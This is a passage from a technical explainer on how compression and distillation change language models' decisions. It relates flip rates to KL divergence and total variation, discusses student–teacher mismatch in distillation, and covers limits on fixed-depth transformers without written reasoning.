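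Measurements mostly fit this account. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) covers quantized reward models, which score answers so that other software can compare them. In all 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of flips had an original margin below 2σ. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) covers two language models that fill in several tokens at a time. Where the margin was below 0.1, 47% of choices flipped in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% that the formula predicts.

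The rule is less reliable for chat models that judge other models' answers. For one 3-billion-parameter judge in *The Vulnerability Window*, the formula predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip, but 37.6% did. Verdicts sometimes flipped at margins of 3σ to 5σ, where normally distributed noise would cause almost no flips.

### Forgotten examples and unchanged accuracy

Researchers noticed the pattern in image classifiers before they studied it in language models. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. For each image, they compared the pruned networks' most common label with the unpruned networks' most common label. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 76.7% to 72.6%, but it changed the most common label for 10.27% of the images.

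The images affected by pruning were already difficult for unpruned networks, which labelled only 39.8% of them correctly, against 81.2% of the rest. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 43.6% of the affected images required a choice between closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab, against 8.9% of the others. One in five affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the answers lost through pruning were not clearly right to begin with.

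Some of the changes were also noise, because Hooker and colleagues trained a separate group of networks for each method. Storing weights in 16 bits barely alters a network, yet a group's most common label still changed for 2,019 of the 50,000 images. Heavy pruning changed it for 5,136, and only the excess over 2,019 is good evidence of forgetting.

Dutta and colleagues found in 2024 that quantizing language models can change many of their answers with little effect on accuracy. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy moved by no more than about 2 percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Models tend to have smaller probability margins when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more easily. This helps gains keep up with losses, even though a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to another wrong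 option. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the largest Llama 2 model's average margin was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right before compression. Compression then makes 30 of its right answers wrong and changes 53 of its wrong answers. If 45% of those 53, or about 24, become right, accuracy falls by only 0.6 points even though 83 answers have changed. *The Vulnerability Window* reports an even closer balance between gains and losses, with 4-bit rounding changing 6.37% of one judge's verdicts and raising its accuracy by 0.07 points.

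Even when a compressed model gains as many correct multiple-choice answers as it loses, its prose can get worse. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade two-turn conversations, and a Llama 2 model's score fell from 7.43 out of 10 to between 6.80 and 7.23 after quantization. GPT-4's grades were noisy, since a few smaller models scored higher after compression.

### From a reported distance to changed decisions

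A developer who has both the original and the compressed model can count the decisions that differ between them, but a reader of a report usually has only an average KL divergence and has to work out from it how many decisions changed.

In October 2026, Almeida Felicio measured this relation on 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The copies came from nine kinds of change:

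- simple rounding of weights, and two quantization methods that use sample text to limit the damage (GPTQ and AWQ);
- three pruning methods (magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT) and the removal of whole layers;
- quantization of the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for earlier text;
- random noise added to the weights.

The flip rate was close to the total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29.

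This makes total variation easy to convert. If a report gives a total variation of 0.03, the expected number of changed top choices in 1,000 tokens is

1,000 × 0.03 × 1.05 ≈ 32

Using 0.89 and 1.29 instead gives a range of 27 to 39. The estimate applies to text that the original wrote, not to text that the copy writes. For comparison, Almeida Felicio found that two GPU routines running the same uncompressed model disagreed on about 2 tokens in 1,000.

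KL divergence is much harder to convert into a flip rate. The flip rate divided by the square root of KL ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across the 54 combinations of model and text, so a KL of 0.01 nats could mean anywhere from 13 to 57 changed choices per 1,000 tokens.

KL is a sound way to rank builds within one report, but it is less reliable for comparing builds from different reports. Almeida Felicio took pairs of copies, measured on different models and texts, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL was lower for the copy with more flips in 10.8% of pairs, and total variation was lower for that copy in 1.3%. When both copies came from the same model and were scored on the same text, these error rates were 0.2% for KL and 0.0% for total variation.

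### Why flips grow as the square root of KL

The square root follows from how each quantity responds to a small disturbance of size ε.

1. Compression moves every score by an amount proportional to ε, so the margin between the top two tokens also moves in proportion to ε.
2. A flip requires a margin smaller than that movement. Close to zero, margins are spread fairly evenly, so doubling ε roughly doubles the share of decisions within reach. The flip rate is therefore proportional to ε.
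3. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so KL starts to grow in proportion to ε².
4. ε is therefore proportional to the square root of KL, and so is the flip rate.

For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, narrowing the gap between their scores by 0.1 gives a total variation of 0.024 and a KL of 0.0012 nats. Narrowing it by 0.2 doubles the total variation to 0.049 but quadruples the KL to 0.0049 nats.

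KL can improve much more than decisions do. Almeida Felicio compared ordinary 4-bit versions of Gemma-3 with versions that Google had trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding. The trained versions had 0.29 to 0.57 times the KL of the ordinary ones, but 0.55 to 0.77 times the flips, roughly the square roots of the KL ratios.

The conversion from KL to flips varies between texts because reports average KL over tokens before the square root is taken. If one copy has a KL of 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, and another has a KL of 0.1 at ten tokens and zero at the other 90, both average 0.01. But flips scale with the square root of KL at each token, and the roots sum to 10 for the first copy and only 3.2 for the second. School mathematics resembles the second case, since most tokens are nearly certain and a few carry most of the divergence. In ordinary prose, the uncertainty is spread more evenly. Total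 variation avoids the problem because it is proportional to ε at every token.

There is also a reason why the ratio of flips to total variation is close to one. Suppose that only two tokens compete, that the leader has probability p, and that g is the gap between their scores. A small shift Δ in the gap moves about p(1 − p)|Δ| of probability from one token to the other, which is the total variation at that position. If gaps are spread evenly, with a share ρ of positions per unit of gap, the average is

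ρ|Δ| ∫₀^∞ p(1 − p) dg = ½ρ|Δ|

The integral equals ½ because p(1 − p) is the rate at which p rises with g, and p rises from ½ to 1 as the gap widens from zero. A decision flips when the gap is smaller than |Δ|, which is true of a share ρ|Δ| of positions, and the shift favours the runner-up, which happens half the time. The share of positions that flip is therefore also ½ρ|Δ|.

Actual text differs from this model in two ways. Other tokens also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation but few flips. Small gaps are also more common than large ones, which increases the number of flips relative to total variation. Almeida Felicio found that the two effects largely cancel, but no theorem guarantees this. The strict upper bound on flips is much higher, and a typical copy reached only 16% of it.

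### Where the conversions fail

Almeida Felicio registered predictions before testing eight of the models on Python code. In all eight, flips still grew roughly as the square root of KL, and their ratio to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05. But the compression methods no longer shared one KL curve. At a given KL, a method's flip rate differed from the curve fitted to the other methods by a median of 7.5%, and by as much as 43%. All eight models failed the registered 5.5% limit, though only 38% of the earlier results would have passed it.

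Total variation was also an imperfect predictor of flips on code. In a later test on three new models, the ratio of flips to total variation fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo, so assuming a ratio of 1.05 would have overestimated flips by about 15%.

The square-root relation also fails under very heavy compression. It held up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, a range that includes most 4-bit models, but beyond that flips grew faster than it predicts. With 2-bit weights, between 94% and 100% of top choices changed and KL reached 8 to 18 nats. No power law can hold in that range, because the flip rate cannot exceed 100% while KL has no upper limit.

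*Sirius-Tiamat*, a study from November 2026, found that total variation was a poor predictor of changed decisions in Laya, a 421-million-parameter model. Laya reads a text, a question and several named options, and gives every option a probability in a single pass. On tasks like those in its training, rounding the weights produced a median of 0.92 decision flips per unit of total variation, while deleting layers produced only 0.07. Removing the top eight of 28 layers moved the probabilities by a total variation of 0.61 but changed 2.4% of decisions.

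The options mostly kept their order, but their probabilities became much more even. This flattening doesn't affect a program that always takes the top option, but it matters to one that refers uncertain cases to a person. Rescaling the scores by a single number, chosen to match the original model's probabilities, corrected most of the flattening without labelled data. Layer deletion had no such dramatic effect on Almeida Felicio's language models, where it caused about 5% fewer flips than other methods at the same KL divergence.

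The flip rate in the study also depended on the questions. The familiar tasks were synthetic items of the kinds Laya was trained on, such as routing support tickets, and the unfamiliar questions came from four public benchmarks.

| Change to Laya | Stored size (MiB) | Flips on familiar tasks | Flips on unfamiliar questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) | 804 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
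| 8-bit weights | 477 | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 6-bit weights | 415 | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 333 | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Top 6 layers deleted | 663 | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| Top 8 layers deleted | 617 | 2.5% | 24.2% |

Narrower margins on the unfamiliar questions explain most of the difference. The top option was less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up in 59% of the unfamiliar questions, compared with 4% of the familiar ones. Laya answered only 37% of the unfamiliar questions correctly, so they serve as a stress test but don't predict results in ordinary use. Still, a flip rate measured on easy questions is likely to underestimate the rate on hard ones.

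Models quantized to the same number of bits can make very different decisions. With 4-bit weights, using one rounding scale for each weight matrix changed 76% of Laya's decisions on the synthetic items, while using one for every 32 weights changed 5.5%. A standard 8-bit conversion in the software library PyTorch, which rounds activations as well as weights, changed 30%. Keeping one type of layer at full precision reduced that to 2.9%.

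### Gains, losses and task scores

A flip rate measures how many decisions changed, but a task score also depends on how many of the changes were improvements. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the two. They call a question a *leapfrog* if the quantized model gets it right and the original gets it wrong, and a *drop* if the reverse happens. On a test of N questions, let V be the number of leapfrogs and drops together, and f the share that are leapfrogs. Then

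new score = old score + V(2f − 1)/N

If 80 of 1,000 answers change between right and wrong, the score stays the same when half of them change from wrong to right, and falls by 0.8 points when 45% do. Changes from one wrong answer to another do not affect the score. Of the 171 decisions that 4-bit rounding changed on Laya's unfamiliar questions, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and 71 were wrong both before and after.

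Nikolić and colleagues then tested whether fidelity measures that take little compute predict task scores. They evaluated 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model, on tasks including programming, mathematics and tool use. Across all versions, those with higher KL divergence from the original model tended to have lower average scores. The rank correlation was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Most of that relationship came from badly damaged versions. Among the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant.

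In the same near-original groups, KL still tracked the number of leapfrogs and drops, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55, but it was only weakly related to the share that were leapfrogs. Replacing KL with other measures, including how often the two models had the same top choice, did not make scores predictable again.

The lack of a significant correlation in the near-original group does not show that the true correlation is zero. The researchers limited the group to KL values below which the correlation was not significant, so the result partly follows from how they chose the group. They got similar results when they instead selected versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score. But versions with nearly equal scores are hard to rank by any measure, because random variation in the benchmarks can be as large as the differences between them. Most of these groups also had only 16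 to 22 versions, so a moderate correlation could go undetected. The results support using KL to reject damaged versions and then running the actual tasks to choose among the rest.

### Which decisions changed, and what they cost

A flip rate counts every flip equally, whether it replaces a comma or turns a refusal into an answer. *Precision on Demand* (2026) therefore sorts flipped tokens in mathematics solutions by type, since a wrong number or operator directly changes the arithmetic. Differences in which tokens flipped may explain why Almeida Felicio's two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had nearly the same flip rate but very different accuracy. The flip rate also leaves out a flip's later effects, which matter especially for a pruned robot policy.

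The original model's errors help predict which harmful changes compression will cause. When compression changes a close decision, the model usually switches to its second choice, which the uncompressed model would sometimes have chosen anyway. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports this pattern in tool-calling agents. Only 0.18% of the quantized agents' failures were of a kind that the originals had not shown. One original model, Gemma-4, tended to call plausible tools that did not exist, and it did so more often after quantization. A tester can therefore start by measuring how much more often each of the original's known failures occurs, even if the average score has not changed.

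## Why do distilled students fail to match their teachers?

A quantized or pruned model starts from the original's weights, so it begins close to the original. A distilled student usually starts from its own weights, often far fewer of them, and has to learn the teacher's behaviour from examples. Both models score every possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Distillation first divides the scores by a temperature τ, and the standard loss is

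L = −τ² Σₐ p_τ(a) ln q_τ(a), where p_τ = softmax(z_teacher/τ) and q_τ = softmax(z_student/τ)

At τ = 1, this loss equals forward KL plus a constant, so it is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. A higher temperature gives unlikely answers more weight. If the teacher's scores for three answers are 6, 3 and 0, the probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002 at τ = 1, but 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13 at τ = 4. The factor τ² offsets the smaller gradients that come with softer probabilities.

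### Identical networks that disagree

Stanton and colleagues first tested how closely a distilled student can match its teacher in an easy case. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small network, trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits. The student had the same architecture, and its training data included 60,000 digit images and up to about 700,000 images of other handwritten characters. With enough examples, it gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99% of test images. The teacher was wrong on about 15% of them, so the student must have copied nearly all its mistakes.

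The result was very different for ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The student again had the teacher's architecture, a setup called self-distillation, so it could have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. But the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even when the training set included extra synthetic images.

With little distillation data, this student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it had failed to copy the teacher. With more data, the student agreed with the teacher more often, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

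### Capacity, architecture, data and optimization

Lack of capacity can't explain why a student fails to match a teacher with the same architecture. Stanton and colleagues also tried copying ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, into students deeper than any single member. The extra depth raised agreement by at most 3 percentage points. The problem also appeared with other architectures and datasets. Agreement stayed below 85% with VGG networks, an older design, and reached 85.5% on ImageNet and 86.5% on film reviews when a single network was the teacher.

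Students may fail to match their teachers because they see too few training examples, or the wrong ones. One experiment tested this by distilling a five-network ensemble using many ways of altering the training images. Ordinary flips and crops gave 84.5% agreement with the ensemble at temperature τ = 4, and the best alternative, which blends pairs of images, gave 86%. Students distilled from an entirely different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as well, which means that much of the measured agreement came from both models being right.

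Distilling on the teacher's training images might also have kept the student from learning how the teacher behaves on new ones. One experiment tested this by splitting CIFAR-100 in half and training the teacher on one half. A student distilled on the other half matched the teacher better than one distilled on the teacher's own half, but it was less accurate, and the best agreement was still only about 85%.

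The most informative test measured how often a self-distilled student agreed with its teacher on the images used for distillation. With 50,000 synthetic images added, the student agreed with its teacher on only 95% of the distillation images. With the heaviest image alterations, agreement was 60%. The student was failing to match its teacher even on the examples it was trained on.

Stanton and colleagues then studied a smaller network, ResNet-20, whose training agreement was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. Switching to Adam, another common training algorithm, lowered agreement. Starting the student partway between random weights and the teacher's finished weights worked if the start was close enough to the teacher. A student that started 25% of the way still ended up at a poor solution, but one that started 37.5% of the way reached nearly 100% agreement. A perfect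 solution existed, but training from a random start did not find it. Sharing only the teacher's *initial* weights made no difference to test agreement, which was 77% either way.

More data therefore gives the student more information about the teacher, but also makes the examples harder to fit. The heaviest image alterations produced the lowest agreement with the teacher in training, but better test agreement than some milder alterations.

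### When a closer copy is a better model

In self-distillation, copying the teacher more closely doesn't reliably make the student more accurate, because the student can learn little from the teacher that it couldn't learn from the labels. An ensemble is usually more accurate than any single network, so copying it more closely can help. On ImageNet, a single teacher scored 74.8% and its student 75.3%, while a five-network ensemble scored 76.7% and its student 75.6%. The single network's student gained accuracy by deviating from its teacher, but the ensemble's student lost about a point by failing to match its teacher. In Stanton and colleagues' ensemble experiments, the most faithful student was also always the best calibrated, meaning its confidence best matched how often it was right.

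Scarce data has a similar effect, because a teacher trained on far more examples has learned things the student can't learn from its own. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein et al., 2025) trained pairs of identical students on a fraction of the teacher's data, one on the teacher's probabilities and the other on the correct labels. With 10% of CIFAR-100, the student trained on labels scored 35.4% and the distilled one 60.8%. With all the data, they scored 74.4% and 76.5%.

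The gain came mainly from the teacher's particular probabilities for the wrong classes, not from softer targets alone. Spreading a little probability evenly over those classes instead raised accuracy with 10% of the data by only 0.4 points.

Distillation helped most at the dataset sizes where it most increased the student's agreement with the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore revise the earlier conclusion and associate most of the benefit with fidelity, although agreement never reached 100%. However, part of this correlation only reflects the distilled students' higher accuracy. Subtracting the agreement of a student trained on labels does not correct for this, because that student is less accurate.

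### Training on the student's own text

Suppose a student language model writes 7 × 8 = 54 halfway through a problem. The teacher's solutions may never contain that mistake, so a student trained only on them isn't shown how to continue from it. The student can therefore match the teacher closely when continuing the teacher's text but poorly when continuing its own.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers, called rollouts, and the teacher score them. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, give the standard objective, which adds up the reverse KL at every position of the student's answer y to a prompt x:

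L = E_{y ~ student} [ Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y_{<t}) ‖ teacher(· | x, y_{<t}) ) ]

Here y_{<t} is the text before position t. A version that needs less computation uses only the token the student wrote, and takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token divided by the student's. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the result is ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Song and Zheng point out that lowering one token's probability does not identify a better one. A token that has a high probability under the teacher but that the student almost never writes gets little direct correction.

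Training a student on its own text has a smaller advantage over training it on the teacher's text than this reasoning suggests. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

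The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL gave 71 to 73% in every setting, while reverse KL gave anywhere from 35 to 72%. The gradients help explain the difference. For forward KL, the gradient on each token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which lies between −1 and 1. For reverse KL, the gradient contains the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which can become very large. The gradient is also multiplied by the student's probability, so it nearly vanishes for tokens the student now gives almost no probability.

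On-policy training, in which students learn from their own text, did help on harder problems. The students had learned to combine three numbers to reach a target, and when Piskorz and colleagues gave them four, those trained on-policy scored 10 to 15% higher. On-policy training with reverse KL also did best on mathematics problems with longer solutions, though each setting was run only once. In the main tasks, the teacher's answers were around 100 tokens long, so a student had little chance to drift into unfamiliar text.

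The choice of divergence also affects how the trained student differs from its teacher. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) finds that, in a toy model of language, forward KL leaves the student's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, above the teacher's. Reverse KL pushes it below the teacher's, until matching the teacher becomes too difficult and the student's entropy suddenly rises.

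Piskorz and colleagues found a more visible difference when they told a teacher to reason in Spanish. Nearly all the resulting students answered in Spanish, except those trained on their own text with reverse KL, which mostly kept answering in English. The teacher could still continue English text sensibly, so these students could reduce their loss without switching to Spanish.

### When low KL hides poor output

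A student can reach a low KL by writing text so bad that the teacher can't usefully predict what comes next. Forward KL is the cross-entropy between teacher and student minus the teacher's entropy, so it can be small when both terms are large. Piskorz and colleagues saw this early in on-policy training, when the student's text was largely incoherent and the teacher's predictions were nearly random. Both terms approached 12 nats, about the level of a uniform choice over the whole vocabulary, and nearly cancelled.

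After 50 training steps, the students had partly recovered, scoring 37% on the science questions and 56% on the medical ones when sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The science student's accuracy stayed steady up to 0.7 but dropped sharply at 1.0, the temperature used to generate its training text. A match at one temperature is therefore weak evidence of how a student will behave at another.

*Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (Xin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes students that make an early reasoning error or start repeating themselves. The teacher then predicts a plausible continuation of the faulty text, which is close to what the student writes anyway, so the KL divergence between them is low. More than 60% of the rollouts examined contained at least one long stretch of low KL, though some of these stretches may not have followed an error.

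Xin and colleagues ended each rollout where a long low-KL stretch began. Rollouts became 60% shorter, while average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 31.1%, so the text they cut evidently contributed little. Cutting at random positions worked less well.

KL can also rise after the student makes a mistake. In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small agents that solve problems by running Python code. When an agent makes a faulty tool call, the tool's output is added to the text, and the student's predictions quickly diverge from the teacher's. The teacher's predictions also become more erratic, so the high KL is a poor guide to what the student should have done.

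Even a sound teacher helps less as the student's text grows longer. Li and colleagues cut off long student answers at different points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, and 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000.

On some tasks, the teacher's preferences are unreliable. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compares Gemma and Qwen models of several sizes and finds tasks on which the teacher favours solutions with wrong answers more than half the time.

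### The capacity gap

A stronger teacher can produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured it in models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using up to 512 billion tokens of text. They summarise each model by its loss L, the average of −ln of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Their main relation is

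L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses, N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens used for distillation. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by training directly on the same amount of text. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

The second term measures how badly the student mimics the teacher. It shrinks when the student has more parameters or trains on more tokens, and it grows as the teacher improves. In a made-up example, three teachers have losses of 2.8, 2.5 and 2.3, and the second term is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45. Adding the two gives student losses of 2.90, 2.70 and 2.75, so the middle teacher is the best choice.

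The formula predicted student losses to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so Busbridge and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in learning capacity, with a difference in size as a special case. In every case they examined, the KL divergence between student and teacher grew as the teacher became more capable.

As Song and Zheng note, the law predicts the student's loss on real text but not its divergence from the teacher. The second term is always positive, so the formula predicts that every student will have a higher loss than its teacher, although some students in the experiments did better than their teachers.

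Students trained directly on the data matched or beat distilled ones when given enough text or computation. Distillation was worthwhile when text or computation was limited, provided that the teacher already existed or would have other uses.

A larger teacher can also produce a worse student in on-policy distillation. Zhong and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and with a 14-billion-parameter one. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the larger teacher lowered the student's average accuracy "by a notable margin". When they gave less weight to steps on which the student and teacher had diverged, the larger teacher produced the better student. At least part of the gap therefore came from how the training used the teacher.

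It is less certain how often the capacity gap matters in practice. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the gap exists for students trained on a teacher's written reasoning, but questions whether the usual evaluations resemble realistic use.

### When a bigger teacher has nothing new to teach

Some failures that look like a capacity gap have little to do with size. Li and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek student with two teachers that had similar mathematics scores. One was the student after further reinforcement learning. The other, which scored slightly higher, was a 7-billion-parameter model made with the same recipe as the student. Training with the smaller teacher closed more than 80% of the gap between that teacher and the student, while training with the larger one brought no improvement.

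Li and colleagues then trained the reinforcement-learned model to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model. The student's accuracy fell to about where it had been before reinforcement learning, even though the teacher had scored slightly higher than the student. Accuracy fell just as far when the student imitated its own earlier version, because copying replaced its better way of reasoning with an older one.

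The large teacher did not seem to judge student answers any worse than the small one. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it scored the correct one higher about 75% of the time, against 73% for the small teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the large teacher's signals at different tokens may partly cancel in the gradient, but did not test this directly.

In a further experiment, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, tested whether the better teachers simply produced more correct answers. They compared training on problems that both teachers had solved with training on problems that both had got wrong. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the student's average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

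| Student | Teacher | Trained on solved problems | Trained on failed problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 1.5B, extra reinforcement learning | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 7B, same recipe as student | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4B, extra reinforcement learning | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8B, same recipe as student | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The good teachers helped the student just as much on problems the teachers couldn't solve. Yang and colleagues argue that the student learns where in a solution to spread probability over several tokens and where to concentrate it on one. To test this, they gave one teacher another's pattern of uncertainty without changing how the first teacher ranked tokens. A successful teacher's pattern was enough to improve the student. This makes a plain KL figure even harder to interpret, since it does not separate differences in uncertainty from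 differences in which token is preferred.

### What better training has reduced

Better data can reduce some of these mismatches. Li and colleagues trained a student on 200,000 answers written by its teacher before starting on-policy distillation. From the start of distillation, this student's likely tokens overlapped more with the teacher's than those of a student that skipped the first stage, and its final accuracy was higher. The extra training may account for some of the gain. Using the prompt format from the teacher's reinforcement learning also improved results on all three benchmarks.

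In the successful runs, the overlap between the student's and teacher's top 16 tokens rose from 72% to 91%, and the shared tokens held 97 to 99% of the probability. Training only on those shared tokens worked about as well as training on the student's full top 16.

Changing how much each step counts in training also helps. Zhong and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 61.6% on mathematics, science and coding tests. Reweighting alone raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average from 36.3% to 40.8%. Adding a reward for correct answers raised it to 43.0%, still 18.6 points below the teacher.

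Long answers remain a problem. When Li and colleagues let students write answers of 10,000 or 15,000 tokens, the overlap with the teacher dropped sharply late in training. At the longer limit, the student's uncertainty rose first at the end of its answers and then spread towards the beginning. Answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens gave the best results.

In these image-classification experiments, no student with the same architecture as its teacher learned to agree with it fully on a task as hard as CIFAR-100 unless the student started near the teacher's final weights. A smaller student can't start there because the teacher's weights don't fit its architecture. It may also lack the computation needed to reproduce some of the teacher's answers.

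## What can a policy with less computation never copy?

Some mismatches, such as those in self-distillation, are failures of training, because some choice of weights would give a good copy. In other cases, no choice of weights gives a good copy because the reference takes more steps in sequence than the imitator can. The capacity gap may involve both problems. Better data or a better training method can fix a failure of training, but only more computation per decision can help an imitator that can't take enough steps.

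### How many steps fit in one pass

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions at once, using only the output of the layer below. A longer input adds parallel work but no extra layers, so one pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. Writing a token and reading it back gives the model another pass. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, often called a chain of thought, therefore gets about 1,000 sequential passes before it answers.

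Many long tasks need few sequential steps. Suppose five cups stand in a row, A to E, and every move shifts the row one place, with the last cup going to the front. The final order depends only on the number of moves, which a network can count in parallel.

Now allow two other moves. Move x shifts only the first three cups in this way, and move y shifts only the last three. Starting from ABCDE, x then y gives CAEBD, while y then x gives EABCD. The order of the moves matters, so counting them isn't enough. Combining neighbouring moves in pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes 7 rounds for 128 moves and about 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

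He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on lists of such moves, drawn from the 60 rearrangements that x and y can produce together. During training, the researchers showed the networks the correct arrangement after every move, but networks that had to answer directly could still follow only about the first 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Networks that wrote down each arrangement were always right, on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing at random among the 60 arrangements.

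### What theorists have proved

The proofs treat one pass of a transformer as a circuit. Such a pass stays within TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. NC¹ allows only gates with two inputs, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. Composing permutations of five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that no fixed transformer can therefore track these permutations over arbitrarily long inputs, provided that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes.

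Most of this theory assumes that they differ, but nobody has proved it. Under the same assumption, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds more familiar tasks to the list, such as tracking the state of a program as its code gets longer. The standard model also lets the precision of the network's numbers grow slowly with input length. For a fixed-depth network with fixed precision, theorists have proved without any conjecture that it does hardly better than chance at telling whether a long random string contains an odd number of 1s.

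Writing out reasoning steps removes the limit. Some transformer can solve the permutation task exactly if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length. If the number of steps is unbounded, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tests this in practice on four arithmetic problems. On the three that are inherently serial, transformers could express the correct function only by writing out steps.

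He and colleagues turn the limit into a minimum mismatch. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. Suppose that a fixed-depth imitator writes the reasoning in the reference's place, and the reference then answers from that text. Accuracy can fall by at most the total variation between the imitator's reasoning and the reference's own. But the combined system makes only a fixed number of passes, so it can't beat the ceiling. Therefore

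average total variation ≥ reference's accuracy − ceiling

On long lists of cup moves, the imitator's accuracy is at most about 1/60. If the reference solves 95% of them, the total variation distance between the imitator's reasoning and the reference's must be at least 0.93. This bound does not apply to a small student that writes its reasoning token by token, because its number of passes grows with the length of the list.

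The theorems don't establish how long an input must be before the limit takes effect. For any fixed input length, a large enough network could store every answer in a lookup table.

### Failures that only look like limits

Poor results without written reasoning are often unrelated to the limit on what a network can compute. He and colleagues also tested a different set of 60 rearrangements for which a fixed-depth solution exists. On lists of 128 moves, networks without written steps reached only 25% accuracy, because training did not find that solution. On the original task, networks that wrote down the arrangement less often than after every move stayed at chance. This also looks like a training failure, since a four-layer network that can follow 30 moves in one pass has enough layers to combine two.

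Large language models fall even further short of what one pass can compute. When He and colleagues described the task in words to Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, none scored above 3% without reasoning, even on lists of four moves. The models did no better on a version that needs only counting. With full reasoning, the largest model solved 62% of four-move problems and 29% of eight-move ones.

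On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, erasing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. Nobody knows the highest accuracy possible on these problems without reasoning. The models had learned to reason before answering, so a model trained to answer directly might recover part of the loss.

### Chess without search

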